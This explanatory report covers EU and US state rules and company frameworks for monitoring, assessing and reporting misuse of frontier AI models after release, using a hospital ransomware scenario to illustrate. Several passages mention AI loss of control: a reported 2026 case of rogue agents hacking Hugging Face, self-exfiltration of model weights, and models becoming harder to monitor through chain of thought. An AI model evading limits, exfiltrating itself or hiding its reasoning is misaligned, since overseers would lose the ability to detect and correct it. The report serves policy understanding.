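# Monitoring and reporting misuse of frontier AI models after release: what laws and company frameworks require

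## The laws, the companies they bind and the stages of a monitoring duty

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose models that developers can build at a given time. When a company releases one, whether by selling access or by publishing the model's files, people outside the company can use it in ways the company didn't intend, such as for hacking, fraud and making weapons. The European Union and the American states of California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that deal with the most serious of these uses after release, and the larger developers have also written rules for themselves. California's law has applied for less than a year, the EU gained the power to enforce its rules in August 2026, and the New York and Illinois laws start to apply in January 2027.

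Suppose a criminal gang opens an ordinary paid account with a developer and uses a released model to break into a hospital group's network. The model writes the code that gets past the login system. The gang encrypts the patient records and demands a ransom, and for two days the hospitals turn ambulances away. Nobody at the developer knows yet, although the gang's whole exchange with the model is in the company's logs, among many millions of others. What does the law now require the developer to do?

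The duty has five stages. First, the developer has to watch for misuse, and it finds the gang through usage logs and tips from users and outside researchers. Second, it has to recognise the event as an incident under the law, which depends on the statutory definition and on how badly the hospitals were harmed. Third, it has to report the incident to a public authority by a deadline. Fourth, it has to correct what went wrong, perhaps by closing the gang's accounts, training the model to refuse such requests or taking the model off the market. Fifth, someone outside the company, such as a regulator or an auditor, has to be able to check that the company did all this.

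If a statute sets a tight deadline for reports but doesn't require monitoring, a developer that never reads its logs may never have anything to report. The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary rulebook for developers, covers every stage. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), signatories commit to monitor their models on the market, track and report serious incidents, restrict or withdraw a model whose risks have become unacceptable, and give independent evaluators free access.

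### Misuse, malfunction and loss of control

The hospital attack is misuse because a person sets out to do harm and the model does what that person wants. A malfunction harms people without anyone intending it, as when a hospital relies on a model to read drug charts and the model gets a dose wrong. In a loss of control, the model acts against the wishes of both its user and its developer and evades the limits they set. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a legislation archive's copy of the California act, opens with findings that cover all three. They describe catastrophic risks "from both malicious uses and malfunctions" and give hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as examples.

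In a real case of loss of control in 2026, rogue OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, warned that such incidents are likely to recur (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The European Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they have had, where these affected the EU and what the companies changed in response.

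The line between misuse and loss of control matters legally, but it can blur when a criminal gives an AI agent a vague order and leaves it to pick the victim. The state laws focus on "catastrophic risk", a foreseeable risk that a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A cyberattack counts only if the model acts "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". Because the gang closely directs the hospital attack, these laws may not cover it, however much damage it does. Expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon counts whether or not a human oversees the model.

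### The instruments

The EU's AI Act contains the oldest of these duties. Article 55 applies to general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning models capable enough to threaten public health, safety, security or society as a whole. Providers must evaluate these models, assess and reduce their systemic risks, and protect them with adequate cybersecurity. They must also track serious incidents and report them, along with possible corrective measures, to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises general-purpose models. Most of the detail on how to comply is in the Code of Practice, which independent experts prepared and the AI Office published on 10 July 2025.

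These duties have applied since 2 August 2025 to models that came onto the market after that date. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* (2025) explains that providers of older models have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission could not enforce the duties until 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the act, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the main rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or built into medical devices, to December 2027 and August 2028. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) lists no delay for general-purpose models, and Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) confirms that enforcement of the model rules began on schedule.

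If anything, the Omnibus gave the AI Office more to supervise. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026) reports that the office now has sole charge of AI systems that run on a general-purpose model when the same provider makes both. That would include chatbots that developers run on their own models, through which a good deal of misuse happens.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It was the first state statute aimed specifically at frontier AI safety. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* traces it to SB 1047, a stricter bill that Newsom had vetoed. SB 53 drops the yearly outside audits that SB 1047 would have required and extends the deadline for incident reports from 72 hours to 15 days in ordinary cases. Developers send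 these reports to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES).

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December 2025. On 27 March 2026 she signed an amendment, negotiated with lawmakers, that repealed the original article and replaced it with one close to California's law. Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives 1 January 2027 as the start date. Descriptions of the act that tie coverage to $100 million in computing costs refer to the repealed text. A new office inside the state's Department of Financial Services will receive the reports.

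Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes it as the third state law based on the same template, and JURIST's *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks* (2026) names OpenAI and Anthropic as developers of the kind it regulates. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but two of its heavier duties, publishing a safety framework and hiring an independent auditor every year, start on 1 January 2028, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). For a year, then, Illinois will require incident reports but not the document in which a developer describes how it identifies incidents. This gap probably matters little in practice, because California already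 requires that document from the same companies.

Frontier AI frameworks began as a voluntary practice, with developers publishing accounts of how they assess and manage severe risks. The states then made these frameworks compulsory for the largest developers. A company must now follow the framework it publishes, so it can break the law by failing to do what it promised. But the company largely decides how much to promise, and a vague framework is hard to violate. According to the California State Assembly's analysis of SB 53, the bill prescribes no particular standards and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks.

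Some company commitments are not backed by any statute. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House's Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, a four-point plan centered on independent audits and internal controls. Duball treats it as a continuation of self-regulation in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (2026).

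| Instrument | Status in December 2026 | Companies bound | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Binding and enforceable | Providers of systemic-risk models on the EU market | 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026; older models by 2 August 2027 |
| Code of Practice, Safety and Security chapter | Voluntary; one way to show compliance with Article 55 | Signatories that provide systemic-risk models | Published 10 July 2025; endorsed 1 August 2025 |
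| California SB 53 | Binding, in force | Frontier developers, with more duties for large ones | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Enacted, not yet in force | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted, not yet in force | Frontier developers, with more duties for large ones | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |
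| Company frameworks | Self-imposed; compulsory for large frontier developers under state law | The company that publishes the framework | Varies; compulsory in California since 1 January 2026 |

### Which developers the laws cover

The EU AI Act presumes that a model has the high-impact capabilities that bring it under Article 55 if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The provider can contest the classification, and the Commission can designate a model below that threshold on other grounds. Tech Jacks Solutions, citing tracking by the research group Epoch AI, reports that more than 30 models exceeded the threshold in early May 2026. The same page gives about 12 for late April, so the figure is best treated as rough.

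The states' threshold is ten times higher, at more than 10^26 operations, and doesn't depend on a judgment about the model's capabilities. The total includes operations from the original training run and from any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. Anyone who has trained or started to train such a model is a frontier developer. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year. Affiliates are companies under common control, so a small laboratory can count as large because of its group's revenue.

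A company whose biggest model took 5 × 10^25 operations to train falls under the EU's presumption but under none of the state laws. A start-up that trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and has annual revenue of $40 million is a frontier developer in all three states, but not a large one.

That start-up has fewer duties than a large developer, but it shares the most urgent one, which is to report critical safety incidents, the states' term for reportable events. Every frontier developer must also publish a short transparency report with each new model, covering such things as intended uses and restrictions on use, and must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Only large developers must write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework, add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments to the transparency report, and send the state regular summaries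 of the risks from using their models internally. Illinois adds the yearly audit, also only for large developers. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* otherwise divide the duties as California does, in almost the same words.

Under this split, if the hospital gang had used the start-up's model and the attack qualified as a critical safety incident, the start-up would have to report it, but no state requires the start-up to set out how it would detect such an attack. New York's main penalty clause names only large developers. California's legislature knowingly accepted some of this gap. It concedes in its findings that models from smaller companies may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and the act requires the state's Department of Technology to make recommendations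 every year, starting by 1 January 2027, on whether the definitions need to change.

### A voluntary code beside a binding article

Article 55 binds every provider of a systemic-risk model on the EU market, whether or not it has signed the Code of Practice. The Code is one way to show compliance. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) offers signatories a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty than other routes. A company that does not sign must explain to the AI Office how its own measures satisfy the act, and it bears the burden of proof.

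Latham & Watkins point out that the AI Office may well expect companies that have not signed the Code to match its standards, for lack of another benchmark, but that the Code would no longer be voluntary if the Office held them to the Code itself. The AI Office can still fine signatories, although it takes their commitments under the Code into account when it sets the amount. It said early on that it would presume good faith in signatories that had not yet implemented everything, but warned that full enforcement would begin in August 2026.

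In September 2026, the Commission's list showed 21 companies that had signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported about 26 first signatories. The number of signatories is weak evidence about safety, because the Safety and Security chapter concerns only the few providers whose models carry systemic risk.

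xAI signed that chapter and left out the ones on transparency and copyright. For misuse after release its partial signature is as good as a full one, because the commitments on monitoring and incident reporting all sit in the chapter it accepted. Meta announced in 2025 that it would not sign, and it does not appear on the list; neither do the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba. Any of them that places a systemic-risk model on the EU market still has to track and report serious incidents under Article 55, and has to convince the AI Office, without the Code to point to, that its way of doing so is good enough.

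## The European duty to keep watching a model after release

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of systemic-risk models to assess and reduce the risks that arise from a model's use. It doesn't use the term "post-market monitoring", but a provider can hardly meet this requirement without finding out how people use the model. Measure 3.5 of the Code of Practice's Safety and Security chapter, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page reproduces in full, commits signatories to monitor a model from the day it goes on the market until they retire it. A signatory that carries out the measure has a good argument that it is meeting this part of Article 55. However, the Code's list of objectives, which Zacherl's *Code of Practice* (2025) reproduces, states that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

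### What the monitoring is for

Monitoring should show whether a model's systemic risk may have become unacceptable and whether the provider needs to update its Model Report, the document that describes the model to the AI Office and justifies putting it on the market. Monitoring also informs the forecasts providers have to make. They sort risks into tiers of rising severity and estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached. Under the Code, they need only make "best efforts" to gather information for these estimates.

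These duties concern the model more than its users. In the hospital attack, the gang's conversations matter under Measure 3.5 mainly as evidence of what the model can do for criminals. A provider could study a sample of its traffic, find that attackers were getting useful help with ransomware and reassess the model, and it would probably have satisfied the measure without identifying that gang. Filtering of user inputs and model outputs appears elsewhere in the Code, in Measure 5.1, as one example of a safety mitigation.

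The duty also depends on the provider's list of systemic risks, because the Code requires monitoring for each risk on it. Every signatory's list includes four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers. Signatories also have to look for other risks themselves, and the Code gives examples such as threats to economic security and democratic processes. Ordinary romance scams run with a chatbot probably fit none of the four, so a provider that hadn't added fraud to its list wouldn't have to monitor for them under this measure.

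### Required steps and suggested methods

Measure 3.5 sets three requirements for the monitoring. The provider must gather information about the model's capabilities, its propensities (how it tends to behave), its affordances (such as the tools and systems it can reach) and its effects. If the provider runs its own products on the model, such as a chatbot, it must monitor the model inside those products. It must also take into account eleven methods that the Code gives as examples.

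Most of the listed methods involve hearing from people outside the company. Providers can collect user feedback, open reporting channels (which may be anonymous), offer incident report forms, pay bounties to people who find flaws, and talk regularly with affected groups. They can set up community-run evaluations and public leaderboards, or support academic research on the model. They can also search software repositories, known malware, public forums and social media for signs of how people are using the model.

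The remaining methods draw on the provider's own records. A provider can log inputs and outputs in ways that protect privacy, and it can analyse the metadata. It can collect information on breaches of its use restrictions and the resulting incidents. It can also monitor things that outsiders can't see, such as hidden chains of thought (the reasoning text some models write before they answer).

"Take into account" is weak wording for a legal commitment. A provider has to consider bug bounties, for instance, but can decide against them. On a literal reading, it could also decide against examining its logs if it could show that other sources gave it enough information. A company with a popular chatbot would struggle to defend that choice, because it must monitor the model within the chatbot and its logs are the most direct record of the model's use there.

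The other flexible word, "appropriate", describes the monitoring as a whole. The Code's glossary defines it as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk, whether through best practices, the state of the art or something more innovative. The recitals, which guide how to read the commitments, add that appropriate measures will often mean at least the state of the art, unless a simpler method can conclusively rule out the risk. They also call for effort in proportion to the risk, so a provider whose model is close to expert level at hacking can't justify the light monitoring that might suit a weaker one.

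Best practice in monitoring is harder to define, because the glossary defines it as what providers of systemic-risk models accept as best, and providers don't yet agree on much. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) sorts the information developers use into data on where and how a model is integrated, how people use particular applications, and impacts and incidents. It finds that developers collect this information inconsistently and rarely standardise their methods, and that some of these methods raise unresolved privacy concerns. Until monitoring becomes more consistent, the AI Office will have trouble faulting a provider for falling short of a common standard.

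The most specific rules in Measure 3.5 govern free access for independent outside evaluators, who test the model but don't observe its users. Small and medium-sized providers may ask the AI Office for help with the measure, but the Code doesn't exempt them from it.

### How findings feed back into the risk assessment

Under Measure 1.2, signatories keep assessing a model's systemic risks for as long as the model exists. They run lighter tests at set trigger points, monitor the model on the market and take account of serious incidents. Depending on what they learn, they widen or deepen the assessment, or carry out a full one. A full assessment means identifying the systemic risks, analysing each one and deciding whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, signatories add safeguards and repeat the process. Signatories can reuse earlier work that is still valid.

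CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, says providers must carry out the full process around major deployment decisions, such as a first release or a significant update. But monitoring can also trigger the process when the provider has released nothing new.

The provider uses monitoring results in the risk analysis stage, which Commitment 3 covers. For each risk, it gathers general information from sources such as research literature and incident databases, tests the model, works out how the harm could come about and estimates its probability and severity. It monitors the model throughout. Suppose the provider assumed that beginners would give up when the model's malicious code failed to run, but monitoring shows the model fixing the code for them. The provider should then raise its estimate of the probability of an attack, even though it hasn't changed the model.

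Commitment 4 then requires the provider to decide whether the risk is acceptable by comparing it with criteria that the provider wrote in advance. For the four compulsory risks, these criteria must include measurable tiers based on the model's capabilities. The provider must also leave a safety margin for uncertainties, including the chance that people will get around its safeguards. If the risk is unacceptable, or the provider can reasonably foresee that it soon will be, the provider must act before it proceeds. It must restrict access to the model, withdraw it or recall it, as necessary, and it must add safeguards and assess the risk again.

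The results reach the AI Office through the Model Report, under Commitment 7. Every Model Report has to explain in detail why the model's risks are acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that explanation would stop holding. When the provider has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" the explanation, it must carry out a full assessment and update the report. The Code gives examples of such grounds:

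- One of the conditions that the provider named in the report has come about.
- The model's capabilities, propensities or affordances have changed materially, for instance because it has gained new tools.
- People use the model, or build it into other systems, in materially different ways.
- A serious incident or a near miss has involved this model or a similar one.
- New developments suggest that the earlier assessment was materially inaccurate.

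| Event | Provider's duty | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| The provider has reasonable grounds to think its explanation no longer holds | Full assessment and updated Model Report | A "reasonable amount of time" after it learns of the grounds |
| The provider's own change to the model is the cause | The same | Before the change reaches the market |
| The model is among the provider's most capable on the market | Updated Model Report | At least every six months, with exceptions |
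| The provider has approved an updated report | Give the AI Office access to it | Five business days, which the provider can extend by up to 15 in some cases |

Only providers that the AI Office considers to be acting in good faith can use the extension, and they must send an interim report without delay. The five days start when the company approves the update, so a slow internal process also delays the AI Office's copy. The only limit on that delay is the "reasonable" time allowed for completing the update.

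A provider can skip the six-monthly update if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances haven't changed since the last report, or if a more capable model is due out in less than a month. Neither exception depends on how people use the model. If criminals start using a model that hasn't changed, the provider can skip the update, and the AI Office will get a new report only if the provider decides that the change in use is material. The update may therefore miss developments that the provider has overlooked or played down.

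### The exemption for similarly safe models

The Code lightens some duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one, called the safe reference model. The reference model must have been through a full assessment that found its risks acceptable, and the AI Office must have its Model Report. A model that was on the market before the Code was published in July 2025 can also serve as the reference without having gone through this process. In both cases, the provider must know the reference model well enough and have no other reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable.

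A new model then qualifies if it meets three tests. First, the provider must foresee no materially different way for the harm to occur. Second, the model must score no higher than the reference model on benchmarks of general ability and of the particular risk, apart from minor gains that don't materially raise the risk. Third, the provider must know of no other difference that could be expected to increase the risk materially. A smaller, cheaper version of an assessed model would be a typical candidate.

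The exemption in Measure 3.5 lifts only the requirement on access for outside evaluators, not the monitoring duty. It applies risk by risk, so a model can be exempt for cyber offence but not for biological weapons. If a model qualifies for every identified risk, the provider is also exempt from the six-monthly update, but must still monitor the model and update its report when the explanation no longer holds. Continued monitoring makes sense for misuse because a cheap model can attract far more criminals than a similar but more expensive one.

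Monitoring can also end the exemption. If evidence from actual use shows that the reference model's risks are unacceptable, that model loses its status. The provider of every model that relied on it then has six months to find another reference model or complete the work it had skipped, which is a long time if people are already misusing the models.

### A worked example: requests for intrusion tools

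Suppose a provider runs a chatbot on its most capable model. In March, its classifiers (automated filters that sort conversations by topic) flag about 300 accounts a week whose users ask for help with intrusion tools, the programs attackers use to break into networks. By June the figure is 2,000 a week, though the provider hasn't changed the model.

The provider must monitor the model inside its chatbot, and cyber offence is on every signatory's list of risks, so the increase is the kind of information that Measure 3.5 is meant to catch. The Code doesn't set a number of accounts or a rate of growth at which the provider must react, but it requires the provider to decide how much further to look based on what it learns.

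The count alone doesn't show much, because security professionals write intrusion tools to test their clients' networks and students ask about them for coursework. The provider would also want to know whether its total number of users has grown just as fast, how often the model refuses, and whether the code it supplies works. It might search hacking forums for mentions of the model, or repeat its cyber tests using the software that these users connect to the model. The Code suggests methods of this kind but doesn't require any of them in this case.

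The provider then has to decide whether the Model Report still holds. Suppose the provider judged the cyber risk acceptable in the report because safeguards stop most unskilled attackers, and named the spread of a reliable jailbreak (a way of wording requests that gets around the safeguards) as a condition that would undermine this judgment. If the provider finds such a jailbreak on a forum and traces the new requests to it, the condition is met, and the provider has to carry out a full assessment and update the report. If the new accounts mostly belong to a university course, it can reasonably leave the report unchanged. Most real cases would fall between these two, and there the provider makes the first judgment of what is material.

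If the provider does carry out the full assessment, the way it wrote its criteria will largely determine whether more misuse makes the risk unacceptable. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is also the public summary of the framework the company keeps under the Code, sets out three tiers for cyber offence. Its examples for the lowest tier include requests for publicly documented exploit information. A model reaches the middle tier when it gives small organisations substantial new ability, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets.

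These tiers mostly measure what a model can do, so a rise from 300 to 2,000 people asking lowest-tier questions doesn't move the model up a tier. The Code requires tiers based on capabilities and allows providers to add other measures. The provider must include the increase in its estimate of how likely an attack is and consider that estimate when deciding whether the risk is acceptable, but the Code doesn't specify how much weight the estimate gets.

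If the provider finds that the risk is unacceptable or becoming so, it has to act. It could train the model to refuse more of these requests, or limit the strongest cyber abilities to vetted users. OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026) describes a similar program, Trusted Access for Cyber, which is meant to reduce misuse while giving legitimate defenders access to capable models. Withdrawing the model is the last resort. The Code doesn't specifically require the provider to close the accounts behind the requests, though most providers would presumably do so under their own terms of use. If one of the users breaks into a network, the separate duty to report serious incidents may also apply.

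If the provider decides instead that its explanation still holds, the AI Office may never hear of the increase. The model hasn't changed, so the six-monthly update isn't required. The main check is Measure 10.1, which requires signatories to keep track of the key decisions in their risk assessments and show them to the AI Office on request, but the Office would have to know enough to ask.

Martino Lena (2026) criticises this kind of discretion in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, arguing that the AI Office enforces the rules partly by the providers' own definitions, and that nobody requires providers to disclose decisions such as when to stop testing as choices they made. Lena proposes a public taxonomy that would make such choices visible without dictating them. The criticism is somewhat overstated for signatories, who have to justify their acceptance criteria in the framework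 they give the AI Office and record their key decisions. It is stronger regarding disclosure to the public, which sees at most a summary.

### Article 72 is a different duty

Article 72 of the AI Act, on "post-market monitoring", applies only to high-risk AI systems, though people often cite it as the source of the duty to monitor frontier models. "High-risk" is a legal category that depends mostly on what a system is for, so a general-purpose chatbot doesn't fall into it just because criminals can do a lot of damage with it.

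Article 72 also differs from Measure 3.5 in purpose. The provider of a high-risk system must set up a monitoring system and a plan for it, and must collect data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, partly from the organisations that use it. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) explains that the aim is to check that the system still meets the act's requirements for high-risk systems, such as those on accuracy, record-keeping and human oversight. Measure 3.5 isn't based on a similar list of product requirements, and the provider monitors a model to learn whether its risks to society are still acceptable.

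If a software firm used another company's model to build a tool for screening job applications, the firm would monitor under Article 72 whether the tool stays accurate and whether recruiters can still overrule it. The company behind the model would monitor under Measure 3.5 whether people were using the model to plan cyberattacks or build weapons. A company that made both the model and the tool would have both duties. Article 72 wouldn't apply to the hospital attack, because the gang used an ordinary chat account.

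The two duties also follow different timetables. Signatories already use Measure 3.5 to help show compliance with an enforceable article. The Digital Omnibus has postponed the main high-risk rules, and Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, lists the monitoring requirement for high-risk systems as in a grace period. The Commission was due to issue a template for monitoring plans by February 2026, but according to its AI Act service desk, the Omnibus gives businesses more flexibility by removing the requirement for a harmonised plan.

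### What the AI Office and signatories have made public

The experts who chaired the drafting of the Safety and Security chapter urged the AI Office to keep adding guidance on how to comply as the technology developed. Little of that guidance is public so far for Measure 3.5. The Office discusses the Code with signatories in the Signatory Taskforce. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* reports that, at the meeting on 17 July 2026, the Office explained how analysing a model's use after deployment can support monitoring and risk assessment and complement tests done before release. This suggests that analysing usage data is a normal part of monitoring, although the Code lists log analysis only as an example. CADE's summary mentions no minimum amount of traffic to analyse and no threshold for acting on the results.

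The Taskforce discussed forecasting risk tiers at its previous meeting, according to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*. Signatories must use their "best efforts" in making these forecasts.

The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, published on 28 October 2026, interprets the commitment on who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk. It analyses the wording, compares it with practice in other safety-critical industries and gives providers a detailed checklist. No comparable guide to Measure 3.5 is public, nor is any technical standard that defines how much monitoring is enough.

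Outside the Commission, METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has drafted a sample framework for providers with a chapter on post-market monitoring. OpenAI (2026), a signatory, published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026, which outlines how the company carries out the measure.

OpenAI's framework lists monitoring after release as one of the sources for its risk assessments. This monitoring uses classifiers, automated detection, human review, investigations and threat intelligence, meaning research into what attackers are doing. OpenAI can also learn of possible incidents from its employees, users, regulators and the press. For harmful manipulation, it relies on monitoring more than on tests before release, because it thinks this kind of safeguard works better against many of the risks, such as covert influence campaigns. The framework's chapter on risk assessment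 doesn't give the share of conversations the classifiers cover, the number of people who review the results or the rise in misuse that would lead to a new assessment. Readers can therefore tell which methods OpenAI has chosen from the Code's list, but can't judge whether it uses them enough for the monitoring to be "appropriate".

The AI Office can demand such details. It sent its first formal requests for information to providers on 24 August 2026, with additional questions on Article 55 for those with systemic-risk models, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Uuk notes that the Commission later also asked OpenAI and Anthropic about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. If those reports are right, some of the Code's suggested methods may already be becoming less useful. For example,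 reading a model's hidden chain of thought helps a provider only as long as the text reflects what the model is actually doing.

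## What European rules count as a serious incident and how it is reported

When misuse of a systemic-risk model causes actual harm, the provider must do more than monitor. Article 55(1)(c) of the AI Act requires it to track and document serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay" and, where appropriate, to national authorities. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, found that in July 2025 only the EU and China had mandatory incident reporting for general-purpose AI.

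Article 3(49) defines a serious incident. Article 55 requires providers to report one "without undue delay" but sets no number of days. Signatories of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* accept a more detailed procedure in Commitment 9, which covers the search for incidents, the contents of reports, deadlines and record keeping. Providers that haven't signed have only the Article 55 standard for timing.

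### Which harms count

Under Article 3(49), a serious incident is an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to any of these harms:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of the management or operation of critical infrastructure
- an infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
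- serious harm to property or the environment

A single death is enough to count as a serious incident, whether or not it results from one of the systemic risks on the provider's list. If a romance scam drives a victim to suicide, the provider of the model that wrote the messages may have to report the death, even if it never had to monitor for such scams. Article 3(49) of the AI Act doesn't limit serious incidents to those involving systemic risks. The provider could object that the Code's recitals call for reading every commitment in light of systemic risk, but the Code gives the act's definitions precedence over its own wording.

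The definition covers only harm that has happened. If the provider catches the hospital gang while the model is still writing the code, and closes the account in time, the event is a near miss and doesn't require a separate report. Wei and Heim define incidents more broadly, to include events that could have caused harm. The European definition leaves out much of what a provider learns about misuse, since a provider that monitors well will stop many attempts before they hurt anyone.

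### How a model can lead to harm

The definition refers to an AI system, but Article 55 binds the provider of a model. A model becomes part of a system when someone adds other components, such as a chat window. The difference hardly matters in the hospital attack, because the gang used the developer's own chatbot. It matters more when another firm builds a product on the model, because the incident then happens in a system the model's provider didn't make.

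Recital 115 of the EU AI Act suggests that the provider still has to report, because it describes the duty as arising when "the development or use of the model causes a serious incident". Recitals guide interpretation but aren't binding. The Code's deadlines similarly depend on the "involvement" of the signatory's model, whoever built the system around it. The mismatch causes the most trouble when there is no system at all, for instance when thieves have copied a model's weights (the files that make up the trained model) but haven't used them yet.

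Misuse is also hard to describe as "malfunctioning". A model that writes working attack code for a criminal is doing what the criminal asked, so the event has to qualify as an "incident", a word the act doesn't define separately. There is little doubt that it qualifies for signatories of the Code, which lists cyberattacks among the reportable events and calls for reporting the inputs that led to the harmful outputs, including any circumvention of safeguards.

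The gang's decision to attack comes between the model's answers and the harm. In many areas of law, a deliberate crime by someone else can break the chain of causation. That is hard to argue here because the definition includes the words "directly or indirectly". Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30* notes that the Commission's draft guidance on high-risk systems, which are subject to the same definition, also accepts indirect causes.

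The European rules set no minimum for the model's contribution, whereas the state laws' definition of catastrophic risk requires a model to contribute "materially". If the gang wrote its own malware and asked the model only to translate the ransom note after encrypting the records, the translation can hardly have led to the disruption. If the model instead wrote the email that tricked a nurse into giving up a password, it helped cause the attack, even though a competent person could have written the same email. The European definition of a serious incident has no exception for help available elsewhere. A provider that reports only decisive help is probably reporting too little, but the rules leave unclear which smaller contributions count.

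### Finding incidents and reporting them

Under Measure 9.1, signatories must consider the monitoring methods in Measure 3.5 as ways of finding incidents. They must also review other sources, such as police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases. They must help users, companies that build on the model and other third parties report incidents by telling them about any direct channels to the signatory or the authorities. A signatory should therefore notice a hospital attack that is in the news. But early news stories may not mention a model, and Measure 9.1 doesn't expressly require the signatory to search its logs for a match.

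Measure 9.2 lists nine kinds of information that signatories must track and report. The initial report covers seven of them:

- when the incident started and ended, at least approximately
- the harm and the people or groups who suffered it
- the chain of events
- the model involved
- the material that shows the model's involvement
- what the signatory has done or intends to do, if anything
- what it recommends that the authorities do, if anything

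A root cause analysis can follow later. It describes the outputs that led to the incident and the factors behind them, including the user's inputs and any safeguard failures. Later reports must also include related patterns from the provider's monitoring, such as data on near misses. Signatories report to the best of their knowledge and record what they don't yet know. They provide more detail for more severe incidents and redact what other EU laws require them to withhold.

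The Code's recitals state that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* compares this to the EU's data protection rules, under which reporting a breach doesn't automatically lead to sanctions, but questions whether the principle will hold in practice. The doubt is reasonable because a full report includes the provider's own account of how its safeguards failed. That statement in the recitals doesn't rule out action by the AI Office over a violation that the report reveals.

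Signatories must keep the documentation they gather under Commitment 9 for at least five years. The Code warns that evidence may already be scattered, overwritten or lost by the time a provider learns of an incident, so providers should start tracking before one happens. But Commitment 9 sets no minimum period for keeping ordinary chat logs. If a provider deletes them after 30 days and first suspects the gang on day 45, it may have no conversations left to analyse.

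### Deadlines and what starts them

Measure 9.3 sets the deadline for the initial report according to the type of harm.

| Event or document | Time limit for signatories |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Initial report within 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the theft or self-exfiltration of model weights | Initial report within 5 days |
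| Death of a person | Initial report within 10 days |
| Serious harm to physical or mental health, infringement of fundamental-rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment | Initial report within 15 days |
| Incident still unresolved | Intermediate report at least every four weeks after the initial report |
| Incident resolved | Final report within 60 days of resolution |
| Documentation | Kept for at least five years from its own date or the date of the incident, whichever is later |

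The deadlines for initial reports are counted from the day the signatory becomes aware of its model's involvement, which can be weeks after the harm. The signatory has to report if it suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that the model caused the harm, even if it has no proof.

The Code is less clear about when the reporting period starts for a provider that only suspects its model was involved. On a strict reading, the provider isn't yet "aware" and could delay the deadline by investigating slowly. The Commission's draft guidance on high-risk systems is stricter. According to Taylor Wessing (2025), the period starts under that guidance when the provider knows of a potentially serious incident and has found a causal link or a reasonable likelihood of one. The AI Office would have good reason to read the Code the same way, since otherwise its reference to suspicion would have little effect.

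The Code sets these deadlines in "days" but uses "business days" elsewhere, so weekends presumably count. Signatories can miss the deadlines only in "exceptional circumstances", which the Code doesn't define. A signatory may cover several similar incidents within the reporting period in one report if it meets the deadlines for the first.

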